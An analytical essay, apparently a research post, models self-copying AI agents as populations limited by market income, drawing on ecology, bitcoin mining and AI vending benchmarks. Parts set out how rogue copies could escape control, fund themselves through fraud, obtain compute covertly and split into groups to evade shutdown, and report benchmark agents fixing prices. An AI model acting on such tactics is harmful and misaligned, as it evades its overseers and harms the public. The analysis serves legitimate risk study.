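In the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), by contrast, an additional processor earns as much as the one before it. The model assumes that AI can do all the work that growth depends on and that the supply of compute keeps growing. All the necessary kinds of work then expand together, so none holds back the others, and output grows in proportion to compute. A human's wage approaches the value of the compute needed to do the same work, and it stays above zero because that compute is scarce and has other uses.

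In this economy, paid work never becomes crowded, and only the supply of compute limits the number of copies. But a copy that rents compute still has nothing left after paying for it. In Hanson's account, its income falls to the price of compute, while in Restrepo's, the price of compute rises to the value of what the copy can produce, as on the cloud with 500 servers. The two accounts apply to different conditions, and Hanson's is closer to the situation of today's agents, which can do only some kinds of work and compete for customers whose budgets don't grow when another agent starts up.

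### Whether the pool of work is fixed

A model with a fixed inflow A might seem to commit what economists call the "lump of labour fallacy", the belief that there is only so much work to go round. This belief is wrong because cheaper labour creates demand and new workers are also customers.

The elasticity formula already accounts for lower prices. At E = 2, halving costs quadruples the number of copies, but they still stop multiplying when each earns only f*. Barnett makes a similar point about human workers, who may always find another job, but not necessarily one that pays enough to live on. Crowding requires only that the pool of paid work grow more slowly than the copies can multiply.

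That is an easy condition to meet. If the pool grows by a fraction g each day, the population eventually grows at the same rate, and each copy earns

f = f* + g · b

The extra g · b pays for the additional copies. In the example, each copy earns $0.57 a day above break-even if the market doubles every year, and about $7 a day above break-even if it doubles every month. The copies would avoid crowding altogether only if the market grew by 7.8% a day, which is as fast as they can multiply when work is plentiful.

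Agents might also find work that nobody had offered before. New products sometimes add to a market. *Demand for LLMs* found that two of Google's Gemini models attracted new use without obviously taking it from rivals. But a second copy of the same agent is not a new product, so it finds a new niche only if it does something different. If it succeeds, other copies can follow within days. Each new niche adds its own inflow and so raises the total carrying capacity, but copies eventually fill it too.

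Trade between copies only moves money around inside the population, even if each new copy is also a customer and demand grows with the population. When one copy pays another $100, their combined balance doesn't change. Most of the costs that Qu and colleagues list, such as cloud servers, model calls and transaction fees, go to outside companies, so the money for them has to come from outside too.

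Trade between copies helps when it replaces something they used to buy outside. In the earlier case, where copies supply $1 of each other's $10 of daily upkeep, the carrying capacity rises from 732 to 798. Specialisation could also make copies more productive for outside customers. But trade between copies can't entirely replace outside income. In the microbial model of Faul and colleagues, if cells release all the energy they take in for others to use, none is left for growth.

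The outside sellers might spend some of their revenue on the copies' services, which would add to the copies' income. If they spent 10% of what copies paid them, the carrying capacity would rise to about 814. At 50%, it would reach 1,464, double its level without this spending. As the share approached 100%, the supply of machines would limit the population instead of demand, much as in Restrepo's economy. Copies that owned their machines and made their own electricity would also depend much less on outside income. When a population rents servers today, nearly all of the rent goes to companies that spend it on chips, power, staff and dividends.

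### The income that a million rogue copies would need

*Rogue Replication Timeline* is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in story form. Its author, Alvin Ånestrand, imagines AI agents escaping human control and multiplying, with a capable open model starting the first wave in mid-2026. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026, and about a million by early 2027. November 2026 has passed, and nobody has reported a population close to 100,000.

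About 70% of the imagined copies in November exist to earn money, legally or illegally, and most send part of it to the people who started them. Another 20% carry out cyberwarfare and start with government money. The scenario includes a "saturation" level at which bottlenecks stop further growth. In a comment, Ånestrand puts the maximum at a few million copies because the model they run on is so large. The scenario includes no figures for what a copy earns or costs.

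The estimated break-even incomes for agents in late 2026 allow a rough calculation.

| Break-even income per copy | 100,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| $12 a day (cheap model, cached input) | $0.4 billion a year | $4.4 billion a year |
| $36 a day (Fable 5.2, cached input) | $1.3 billion a year | $13 billion a year |
| $125 a day (Fable 5.2, no caching) | $4.6 billion a year | $46 billion a year |

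Government money would reduce these totals somewhat, and payments to the people who started the copies would increase them. If those people took 20% of all income, a copy that needed $36 a day would have to earn $45.

Income alone doesn't seem to rule out the smaller population, particularly if it includes money from fraud and theft. Reaching a million copies would be harder because, in the middle row, copies would have to find nearly $12 billion a year of additional income within a few months, while competition among them pushed prices down. Crime would give them more sources of income, but it would also raise the loss rate, because governments in the scenario go after the most harmful copies first.

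By early 2027 in the story, most copies run on a stolen frontier model that needs a lot of memory. If each copy needed eight processors of its own, each at an assumed $2 an hour, it would cost $384 a day to run, and a million copies would cost about $140 billion a year. Copies that shared processors would cost much less.

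## Evidence of crowding in markets where compute earns money

Nobody has yet observed a population of self-copying AI agents fill its market. But researchers can test two separate parts of the theory in markets where anyone with a computer can try to earn money. The first is that income per seller falls as the number of sellers grows, and the second is that new sellers keep arriving until that income has fallen to the cost of operating.

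### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining comes closest to the model. Miners run machines that guess numbers, and whoever first finds one that fits the next block of transactions receives newly created bitcoin plus the senders' fees. Every 2,016 blocks the software resets the difficulty so that a block takes about ten minutes however many machines are running. Since April 2024 each block has paid 3.125 new bitcoin, so all miners together share about 450 a day. *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (BTC Mining Markets, 2026) reports that fees add only 0.61% to this fixed reward.

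Digitopoly's *A limit to Bitcoin scale?* (2018) gives the economics in a few lines. Someone who owns n of the N units of computing power on the network can expect n/N of the rewards. If a block pays P, and a unit costs c to run for the time one block takes, it pays to add units as long as P/N is above c. Entry stops when

N = P/c

This is the same as the carrying capacity of a population of copies, except that it has no term for lapsed work, because every block reward is claimed. Budish (2025) starts from the same zero-profit condition in *Trust at Scale* to work out the economic limits of blockchains. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) shows that only one value of N satisfies this condition, and that computing power joins the network when N is below that value and leaves when N is above it.

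In *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, Prat and Walter (2021) built a model that accurately forecast the network's computing power from bitcoin's dollar price alone. In the model, free entry sets an upper limit on revenue per unit of computing power. When revenue reaches the limit, people buy machines until it falls back. Below the limit, nobody buys machines, but owners keep running the ones they have as long as revenue covers the electricity, because they can't recover the purchase price by shutting them off.

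The halving of April 2024 was a natural experiment, because it cut the reward from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoin overnight. Difficulty, which tracks total computing power, was about 86 trillion at the time. It fell slightly over the next few months, then rose to a record 155.97 trillion on 29 October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). Between the halving and that peak, difficulty rose by about 80% and bitcoin's price by roughly three-quarters. New machines absorbed nearly all of the extra money, so each unit of computing earned about as much in October 2025 as it had just after the halving.

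The number of machines mining bitcoin both fell and rose in 2026. Mining difficulty dropped to 124.93 trillion in mid-June, 20% below its peak, and was back at 148.36 trillion in October. In mid-November it fell by 9.13% as miners switched off hardware while bitcoin's price slid, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin mining difficulty falls 9.13% to 134.8 trillion* (2026). At a given bitcoin price, that drop raises the revenue of every machine still running by 10%. Two weeks later difficulty rose by 7.61%, which lowered revenue per unit of computing power by 7.08%.

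The 7.08% follows arithmetically from splitting the same reward among more machines. The theory also requires owners to respond to changes in earnings, and the sequence of exit, better pay and return looks like such a response. It isn't proof, because bitcoin's price was changing too.

### Old machines and new ones

*Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports that mining revenue fell to a record low of $19.04 a day per petahash per second on 6 December 2026. A petahash per second is a unit of computing power equal to a quadrillion guesses a second. The previous record low, set a week earlier, was $25.93. Mining difficulty did not change between the two dates, so nearly all of the drop must have come from bitcoin's price. The record low is therefore weaker evidence of crowding than it looks, because total mining revenue had itself shrunk, to about $20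 million a day.

Belov compares two machines from the same manufacturer at an electricity price of five cents per kilowatt-hour. The last column shows each machine's break-even level, calculated from those figures.

| Machine | Revenue per day | Electricity per day | Left over | Revenue needed per petahash per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S21 XP | $5.14 | $4.37 | $0.77 | $16.20 |
| Antminer S19K Pro (older) | $2.28 | $3.31 | −$1.03 | $27.60 |

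The older machine, the S19K Pro, was already losing money at the November low. An expected 6.59% cut in difficulty would raise revenue only to about $20.40 at the same bitcoin price. About 31% of the network's computing power would have to leave for the machine to break even. Some owners can still run it because its revenue covers the power bill where electricity costs less than about 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

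The newer machine still earns more than its electricity costs. If every miner ran S21 XPs on five-cent electricity and ignored all other costs, the rewards would support 18% more computing power than the network had. But a newcomer also has to buy the machine, and at an assumed price of $2,000, paying it off with the 77 cents a day left after electricity would take about seven years.

The income needed to justify adding a machine is well above the income at which an existing one shuts down. *Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining* (2020) models how this affects the size of the network. When mining is profitable, entry brings computing power to its equilibrium at once. When there is too much computing power and miners can neither sell their machines nor turn them off, they stop buying, and the excess disappears only as fast as better technology makes the old machines obsolete. Real miners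 can turn machines off, so real exits are faster.

Copies that rent servers by the hour have almost no sunk server costs, so their number should track a fall in income more closely than the size of the mining network does, unless each copy has also paid for accounts and a reputation.

*Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) models cryptocurrency miners with unequal costs and finds that those with lower costs stay active and make a profit, while the rest drop out. Total spending equals the total reward only if all miners have the same costs and anyone can join. Copies in one lineage have the same costs, so the equal-cost case applies to them.

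### How mining differs from selling work

A Bitcoin mining machine earns its share of revenue as soon as it starts, without having to find customers, collect reviews or compete on price. Crowding shows up only in revenue per unit of computing, which falls in inverse proportion to total computing power as machines join. An agent that sells work can lose income through lower prices, longer searches for customers, or exclusion from a platform. Its customers may also spend more when prices fall, whereas adding mining machines doesn't increase the number of bitcoins issued.

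People, rather than the machines themselves, buy new mining machines with profits, loans or investors' money, and may do so because they expect a higher bitcoin price next year. The network can therefore grow faster than its own surplus would allow, or even while it is losing money. The history since 2024 is good evidence for a ceiling set by income and cost, but it doesn't test the growth rate (f − c)/b at which a population of copies approaches that ceiling.

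### Three vending machines in one place

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test from Andon Labs, AI agents compete for customers. It uses the same simulated year as the solo Vending-Bench 2, but several agents each run their own vending machine at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and make agreements, although Andon Labs scores each agent only on its own balance.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six solo runs of each model, followed by four games in which the same three models competed, so their results alone and in competition can be compared directly.

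| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Average | $11,400 | $8,851 | −22% |

Each of the three agents ended up with less than one agent alone, but together they made 2.3 times as much. If a single machine had already been serving nearly every customer, the three would have split about $11,400, or $3,800 each. Either one machine couldn't meet all the demand or lower prices brought in more buyers, but it's impossible to tell which from the balances alone.

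In the running example, going from 100 copies to 300 lowers income per copy by 23%, almost the same as in the Arena. In this early part of the curve, each new copy still adds a lot to total income. But there are only four games, and solo results vary by $1,000 or more between runs, so the 12% and the 27% may not really differ.

The Arena was far below its carrying capacity. Model fees for a solo year came to $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's fees, which work out to $2.22 a day, are lower than its likely token count suggests. Even if the Arena's emails and haggling doubled these fees, every agent would have had thousands of dollars left to start another machine. The rules fixed the number of machines, so the agents could not use that money to add a fourth.

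### Undercutting and price-fixing

The Arena's agents compete mostly on price. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch on one game in which three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Some models try to stop the undercutting by colluding. In the five games of Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 started a price-fixing scheme. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5 never did. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games but also broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Versions of one model vary so much that there's little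 basis for predicting whether the next one will collude.

A cartel of copies could raise the carrying capacity of a market by fixing prices, even with the same customers. Suppose the sellers at one location sell 100 bottles a day at $2.15. After paying for the drinks, they share $65 a day, enough for five copies that need $13 each. If a price war cuts the price to $1.80 and raises sales to 130 bottles, they share only $39, enough for three. But a high price attracts newcomers, and unless the cartel can keep them out, they will join until each copy earns only the break-even income. Crowding then lowers each copy's sales rather than the price.

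Whether prices fall seems to depend on what the sellers can see. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), some groups of language-model sellers ended up near the price a monopolist would charge. Other groups, which could see rivals' prices and had summaries of past ones, settled at the competitive level, where no seller can gain by changing its price alone. This information seems to have made it harder for them to coordinate on high prices.

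*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* found a similar pattern in a simulated freelance market, where agents underbid each other and pay kept drifting down when the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices. Agents also spent less time training. The paper compares these results with evidence that open auctions depress wages for human freelancers.

That market was crowded from the start, because the ten agents could take three jobs each per round, or 30 in total, and clients posted only 16. The most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, won 93% of its bids, at an average of 55% of the client's posted budget. Qwen3 bid 87% of the budget, won 47% of its bids, and earned about a fifth less overall. Because clients posted the same number of jobs whatever the agents charged, every price cut reduced the agents' total earnings. On a real platform, cheaper work would probably bring in some new jobs.

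Average profits can hide large differences between agents. *Market-Bench* (2026) put 20 different models into one simulated market as retailers, who bid for stock and then sold it to buyers whose total demand was set at 95% of the supply. A few models made high profits in run after run and built up capital, while many stayed near break-even. Twenty copies of the best model would have had to compete with each other, so its profits in a mixed group are weak evidence of what a lineage of its copies would earn.

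### Songs, software and bug reports

Outside simulations, AI output has most clearly flooded places where adding one more item costs almost nothing. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026. On peak days these made up more than half of all uploads, but they accounted for only 1–3% of streams.

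Crowding here reduces the chance that anyone plays a given track, but not the payment per stream. The total payment doesn't grow with uploads either, because streaming services generally pay artists out of a share of their revenue, and another thousand songs a day bring in few new subscribers. AI tracks' low share of streams reflects lost access as well as listeners' taste, because Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. In 2025 up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. If that proportion still held, real listeners' plays of AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams.

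The formula N = P/c may explain why people keep uploading tracks when so few people listen. When c is a fraction of a cent, a small pool of money can support a very large number of tracks. A copy that needs at least $12 a day can't persist on such small returns, but it could produce thousands of tracks itself. The number of items in a flooded market is therefore a very poor guide to the number of agents the market could support.

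Software shows a narrower kind of crowding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Competition for users can't explain most of that gap, because it arises before any user is involved. The gap suggests that writing code was not the main limit on releases. Downloads did not keep pace with releases, so the average release reached fewer people, as crowding predicts. The study counted downloads, not payments, so it doesn't show whether total spending on software grew.

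Crowding can end a bug bounty, a program that pays for reports of security flaws, as well as lower its average payment. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. A false report takes almost no effort to send, but a maintainer has to spend time ruling it out. In the model, ending the bounty reduced the inflow of paid work, A, to zero for careful and careless reporters alike. A chemostat's feed doesn't depend on the population, but crowding can end the inflow in this kind of market, much as spam can permanently drive away a newsletter's audience.

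### When income decides how many sellers there are

A crowded market caps a population of copies only if the copies' income determines how many of them there are. In most of these cases, something else sets the number. Andon Labs chose to have three vending machines, the freelance simulation had ten agents throughout, and people who upload songs pay for their computers with money from other sources. These markets provide evidence about how income falls as sellers multiply, but they can't show a population growing until low income stops it.

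The simulated market in *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) comes closer because it copies successful agents. It has 25 agents, five on each of five models. In each round, every agent receives tasks from its own client and must hire another agent to do them. The hired agent pays for the compute and is guaranteed half of the agreed price. After seeing the result, the agent that hired it decides how much of the other half to pay.

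Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest, including its model and skills. Income therefore determines which agents multiply, but the total stays at 25 whether the agents make or lose money.

Even without that rule, *Diagon* might never become crowded. Each agent brings its own client and tasks, so doubling the number of agents would double the work. The rewards are also high, at five times what a baseline model spends on the task, and more for hard tasks. An experimenter could test carrying capacity in this market by holding the total number of tasks fixed, letting any agent with enough money pay for a child, and removing an agent only when it could no longer pay its bills. The theory predicts that the population would then grow until the average agent earned only enough to break even.

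## Competition between lineages: the lowest break-even level wins

When a lineage fills its market, its copies reduce open work to the level at which they just break even, $963 in the running example. A second lineage can enter that market if its copies can break even with less open work.

### The R* rule

When several populations share one limiting resource, the population with the lowest R* drives out the rest. Ecologists call this *competitive exclusion*.

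1. Each population grows when the resource is above its own break-even level and shrinks when it is below.
2. A population living alone grows until it has drawn the resource down to that level.
3. A newcomer with a lower break-even level finds more of the resource than it needs, so it multiplies.
4. The newcomers' consumption pushes the resource below the level the first population needs, and the first population starts to shrink.
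5. The resource stops falling only at the newcomer's break-even level, where the first population can't replace its losses.

These steps don't rule out populations that rise and fall forever. In 1977 Sze-Bi Hsu, Stephen Hubbell and Paul Waltman proved that this can't happen in a chemostat whose species all follow Monod's curve. Hsu (1993), in *Models in Microbial Ecology and Related Problems in Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations*, sketches a proof that combines the nutrient level and the population sizes into a single quantity that never increases. That quantity settles only when the species with the lowest break-even level is alone and the nutrient is at that level, so every mixture ends in that state.

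The result also holds for species with different loss rates, so it covers the model of copies. Growth per copy is Monod's curve multiplied by v/b, minus a constant loss of c/b + m, which is the form the proof requires.

The ecologist David Tilman named R* and tested the idea on algae. His approach is more practical than older competition models because ecologists can measure R* by growing each species alone, whereas they had to grow the species together to measure the older models' coefficients. Similarly, one could predict which of two lineages will win from their separate financial accounts, before they compete.

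### Tests with bacteria and algae

Hsu describes three experiments from 1980 in which Hansen and Hubbell tested the prediction with bacteria that competed for tryptophan. They first grew each strain alone to measure its growth curve, then calculated its break-even level and predicted the winner.

The first experiment was between a strain of *E. coli* and a strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The second was between two variants of the *E. coli* strain, one resistant to the antibiotic nalidixic acid and the other to spectinomycin. In both experiments the predicted winner won, although it started with far fewer cells than its competitor.

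The third experiment used the two *E. coli* variants again, with just enough nalidixic acid to bring their break-even levels close together. Both variants were still present when the experiment ended after 120 hours. This agrees with the theory, but it doesn't show that the two could coexist permanently. If their growth rates differed by 0.001 per hour, their ratio would change by only 13% in 120 hours.

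Tilman (1977), in *Resource Competition between Plankton Algae*, tested competition for two resources in 76 long-term experiments with *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*. Both are diatoms, algae that need phosphate as well as silicate for their shells. *Asterionella* won when phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* won when silicate did. They coexisted when a different nutrient limited each species. The same model explained almost 75% of the variation in their relative numbers along a natural gradient in Lake Michigan.

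Tilman's 1981 follow-up, *Tests of Resource Competition Theory Using Four Species of Lake Michigan Algae*, covered all six pairings of the four species. The results "often agreed" with the predictions, a weaker result than in 1977.

A species' R* also changes with its surroundings. According to *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* (1981), *Asterionella* grows at up to 0.8 per day at 13°C and 0.66 at 24°C, while its half-saturation constant for silicate rises from 2.1 to 10 micromoles per litre. In a culture that loses 10% of its cells a day, *Asterionella* would therefore reduce silicate to 0.3 micromoles per litre at 13°C but only to 1.8 at 24°C. A competitor with an R* of 1 micromole per litre at both temperatures would lose to it at 13°C and beat it at 24°C.

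Ecologists disagree about how well the wider literature supports the rule. In 2005 Miller and colleagues counted eight experimental papers that supported the R* concept and five that went against it. Wilson and colleagues, who were familiar with some of the five opposing papers, replied in *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R\* Concept* (2007). They argued that 12 of the 13 papers support the concept and that the remaining one was not a proper test. They added that the literature on microbes and aquatic life contains many more supporting experiments.

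Miller, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis*, answered that most well-run experiments do support the theory. But they found relatively few such experiments in 1,333 papers that cite Tilman, mostly on freshwater algae and plants in laboratories or small artificial ecosystems. So the two groups disagree more about how far the rule applies outside laboratory experiments than about whether it works in them.

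The evidence for the theory is good when there is a single shared resource. The theory for two resources depends on predictions about supply and consumption rates, which Miller and colleagues consider the least tested. Later tests have covered a wider range of organisms, and Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) list controlled experiments on bacteria, plankton and land plants.

### A cheaper rival and a more productive one

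Suppose two rivals separately enter the market that the first lineage has filled. One runs on cheaper compute. The other uses a better and more expensive model that lets a copy earn up to $80 a day. The market and the loss rate of 1% a day stay the same.

| | First lineage | Cheaper rival | More productive rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most a copy can earn per day, v | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Running cost per day, c | $10 | $8 | $25 |
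| Copying cost, b | $300 | $240 | $500 |
| Break-even income, f* | $13.00 | $10.40 | $30.00 |
| Growth per day in an empty market | 7.8% | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| Break-even open work, W* | $963 | $703 | $1,200 |
| Growth per day at $963 of open work | 0 | 1.1% | −0.8% |
| Carrying capacity when alone | 732 | 928 | 313 |

The cheaper rival's copies earn $13 a day at first, like all the others, but they need only $10.40 to break even. They multiply until open work has fallen to $703. At that level, a copy of the first lineage has 40 cents a day left after running costs and would take two years to pay for a successor. Copies last only 100 days on average, so the first lineage shrinks.

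The more productive rival does better than the first lineage in an empty market. In the full market, each of its copies earns $26 a day, twice as much as a copy of the first lineage, but keeps only $1 after running costs. That is too little to replace the copies it loses, so the rival dies out. If the rival had arrived first, the market would have settled at $1,200 of open work, where a copy of the first lineage earns $15, enough for that lineage to invade.

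When all lineages find work equally easily, meaning that they have the same h, the comparison reduces to one fraction. The formula for W* can be written as

W* = h · (f*/v) / (1 − f*/v)

A lineage wins if it needs the smallest share of its maximum income to break even. That share is 32.5% for the first lineage, 26% for the cheaper rival and 37.5% for the more productive one. A model that doubles what a copy can earn is therefore worth using only if the break-even income less than doubles.

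The cheap models of late 2026 look strong under this rule. With cached input, a copy running on Claude Fable 5.2 has to earn about three times as much to break even as one running on Gemini 4 Carbon, which did almost as well on office tasks. The more expensive model could easily have the advantage on harder work, because a cheap model earns nothing if it can't do the job.

Finding work more easily also lowers a lineage's break-even level, since W* is proportional to h. If the more productive rival could stay just as busy with a fifth less open work, its break-even level would fall to $960, slightly below the other lineage's, and it would win.

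The winner can also depend on the loss rate. At 5% a day, the first lineage and the more productive rival both break even at $3,333 of open work. Above 5%, the rival wins because it pays for a new copy sooner when work is plentiful. *Microbial experiments reveal surprising tradeoff* describes the same reversal in bacteria under serial dilution, where changing the share of the culture transferred each day could change which species won. In simple models, heavier dilution favours the faster grower. If hosts shut down more copies of every kind, a fast-growing lineage might therefore replace a cheap one.

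Exclusion can be slow. If 10 copies of the cheaper rival enter the full market, they take about 14 months to equal the first lineage in number, and about two and a half years to make up 99% of all copies. Developers release better and cheaper models much more often than that, so a third lineage would probably arrive before the second had excluded the first. A rival with half the first lineage's costs would equal it in number in less than four months.

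### What selection favours

If copies pass on their methods and costs, only lineages with low running costs, low losses and little spending on anything but copying survive competition. A lineage that pays its owner 20% of its income has a break-even level (W*) of $1,368, so in a market with $963 of open work it shrinks by 0.9% a day and halves in 80 days. Lineages that limit their own copying are also at a disadvantage. The family of 285 copies that maximises its joint profit leaves more than $4,000 of work open, and at that level an unrestrained lineage with the same costs would grow by nearly 5% a day.

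*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) reaches an extreme version of this conclusion in a model of a whole economy. Firms own machines, and each machine's software divides the machine's output between goods for people and new machines, which inherit the software. Machines that put more of their output into new machines spread faster, as do copies that pay less to an owner.

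Market prices can hold back machines that favour their own kind if buyers can see exactly what a machine's software does. Buyers then pay less for these machines, and the efficient division is stable. But if buyers see only a noisy signal of performance, even a very accurate one, the only stable outcome is that machines produce only machines and people consume nothing. As a machine's bias towards its own kind gets smaller, the penalty buyers can impose shrinks much faster than the machine's advantage in reproduction. Biased machines therefore spread by small steps that buyers can't price properly.

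The mechanism seems sound, but the result describes only where the economy ends up and leaves out how long it takes to get there. In the running example, the number of copies that pay an owner 1% of their income falls by only 0.04% a day in competition with copies that pay nothing, so it takes more than four years to halve. That gives an owner or a government time to respond. Ely and Szentes also leave out any response except through prices.

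Selection works differently if agents redesign their offspring instead of copying themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that write their successors, while people decide how much compute each program's descendants receive. Long-run success depends on how well a program's descendants do over many generations, which the program's own success may predict poorly. Average fitness can fall over time, but it rises to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing an exact, locked copy of itself.

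Current W* values predict which lineage will win only while the copies stay the same. An expensive lineage that is good at designing cheaper successors could beat the current leader if it survives long enough to produce them.

Harris also shows that if deception and usefulness both raise a program's share of compute, selection increases both. Copies that buy their own compute get their share from customers instead of a planner, but the same problem arises wherever customers can't check what they bought. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgment. A market for code that must pass the buyer's tests comes closer to this than a market for investment advice.

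### Lawful services and human workers

The worked example's empty market, with $20,000 of open work, probably doesn't exist for any kind of work that people already buy. Freelancers, agencies and AI companies compete for that work, and they reduce the amount of open work just as a rival lineage would.

Suppose a freelancer in the same market could earn at most $400 a day and needs $150 to stay in the trade. That is 37.5% of the maximum, so a freelancer who found work no more easily than a copy would lose to the first lineage. But an established freelancer has reviews and returning clients. If these halve h to $1,000, freelancers break even at $600 of open work. At that level, a copy would earn $9.23 a day, less than its running cost.

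Some human workers accept even less, because a salary or a partner's income supports them. A population with outside support can keep the amount of open work below its own break-even level indefinitely. The same is true of an AI service that investors pay to run at a loss.

AI companies also have lower costs than the copies that buy inference from them. Inference makes up about $29 of the $36 a day that a copy on Fable needs. If Anthropic's own inference cost were half its list price (an assumption), its agents could do the same work for about $21.50 a day. Customers who get an answer from a chatbot also never post a task, which reduces the inflow A.

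The commercial trials of 2026, in which agents had trouble reaching buyers, fit this picture. Established sellers bid for the same advertisements, so their prices reflect what a customer is worth to a business that already runs well. But the trials fit equally well with the simpler explanation that a new business without a reputation struggles whoever runs it.

### Whether rogue copies could compete

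A rogue copy, meaning one that runs outside any lawful owner's control, has several disadvantages compared with a lawful service. It may pay more for hosting, because hosts that don't check who their customers are can charge more. Banks, platforms and police close its accounts, so its loss rate is higher. It can't easily sign contracts, and many business customers want a supplier they could sue.

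However, a rogue copy pays no tax, spends nothing on legal compliance and doesn't have to make a profit for anyone. Suppose a lawful service has the same costs as the first lineage but loses only 0.1% of its agents a day. It needs to earn $10.30 a day per agent, before taxes, compliance and profit. The table shows what share of revenue those three must take before the rogue copies have the lower break-even level.

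| Rogue copies' conditions | Their break-even income | Share of lawful revenue needed for entry |
|---|---|---|
| Same compute price, 1% lost per day | $13.00 | 21% |
| Compute 30% dearer, 1% lost per day | $16.90 | 39% |
| Same compute price, 3% lost per day | $19.00 | 46% |
| Compute 30% dearer, 3% lost per day | $24.70 | 58% |

A share of 21% is quite possible. Sales taxes of around 20% are common in Europe, though business customers can usually reclaim them. A share of 58% would be unusual. Rogue copies could therefore compete for ordinary work if hosts and payment companies treated them much like anyone else, but even a moderate effort by those companies to exclude them would mostly prevent this.

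The main point of disagreement is how hard it is to keep the copies from getting compute. Enough processors to run a large open model can be rented with minimal identity checks, and some countries might continue to allow this even if most did not. Copies could pay people to buy hardware or register companies for them. They could also split into separate groups, so that finding one doesn't reveal the rest. But it's probably easier to stop payments for compute than to stop the crimes that might fund them. There may also be enough obscure hosts for a few hundred copies but far too few for a million.

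Rogue copies could also get established through illegal work, which lawful services avoid. Copies that sell fraud or stolen data compete only with human criminals and the AI tools those criminals use. Illegal income could also support copies in lawful markets. Suppose that taxes, compliance and profit take 10% of the lawful service's revenue, so that it holds open work at $802. A rogue copy with the same compute price and a 1% daily loss rate would earn $11.44 a day from lawful customers. It would need another $1.56 a day from crime to break even, provided that the crime took little of its time and attracted no extra shutdowns. Crime probably would attract extra shutdowns, however, and if it raised the loss rate to 3% a day, the copy would need $7.56 a day from crime.

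In ordinary paid work, lawful competitors look like a serious obstacle to rogue copies, even if no law targets the copies. Illegal niches are harder to judge because nobody has measured what an agent could earn there.

### Two kinds of paid work

Two lineages can coexist if there is more than one resource. In Tilman's theory, the outcome depends on where the resources come from and how each population uses them. For example, if the resources are open coding work and open translation work, each point on a graph of one against the other represents a possible state of the market.

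A lineage's *zero-growth line* joins all the points where its copies break even. The lineage grows in richer markets and shrinks in poorer ones. Its *consumption vector* is an arrow showing how much of each kind of work one copy takes per day. The supply point is again the state of the market with no copies in it.

*Les Houches lectures on Theoretical Ecology* gives three conditions for stable coexistence:

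- The two zero-growth lines cross.
- At the crossing point, the supply of new resources lies between the two consumption vectors, so that some mixture of the two populations uses up exactly what arrives.
- Each population takes relatively more of the resource that affects its own growth more.

Ecologists call two resources *substitutable* if one can replace the other. Two kinds of paid work are substitutable because a dollar from coding pays for a server as well as a dollar from translation. If income is proportional to open work, a copy of lineage i earns

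f_i = a_i1 · W1 + a_i2 · W2

where W1 is open coding work, W2 is open translation work, and the two a's measure how well the lineage turns each into income. Setting f_i equal to the break-even income gives a straight zero-growth line. Faul and colleagues use equations of the same form for microbes on several outside supplies.

Let the first lineage specialise in coding and the cheaper rival in translation. A copy earns 2 cents a day per dollar of open work in its own trade and half a cent per dollar in the other. The break-even incomes are still $13 and $10.40, so the lines satisfy

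0.02 · W1 + 0.005 · W2 = 13

0.005 · W1 + 0.02 · W2 = 10.40

The two break-even lines cross at $555 of unclaimed coding work and $381 of unclaimed translation work. At that point, a coder earns $11.09 a day from coding and $1.91 from translation, while a translator earns $2.77 and $7.63. If customers post $10,000 of work a day and half of the unclaimed work of each kind lapses daily, both lineages survive as long as coding makes up between 28% and 84% of the work posted. With an even split, the market supports about 286 coders and 559 translators.

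When the two lineages competed for a single kind of work, the same 20% difference in break-even income was enough for one to exclude the other. Here each lineage is four times as good at its own trade as at the other's, so the lines cross unless one lineage's break-even income is more than four times the other's.

The third condition holds automatically for copies that are paid for everything they take, because the lineage that gains more from coding work also removes more of it. A microbe can take up nutrients that do little for its growth, and the Les Houches lectures show that a mismatch between consumption and growth can lead to cycles and chaos. Copies could create the same mismatch by accepting jobs and botching them, which removes work from the market without bringing in money.

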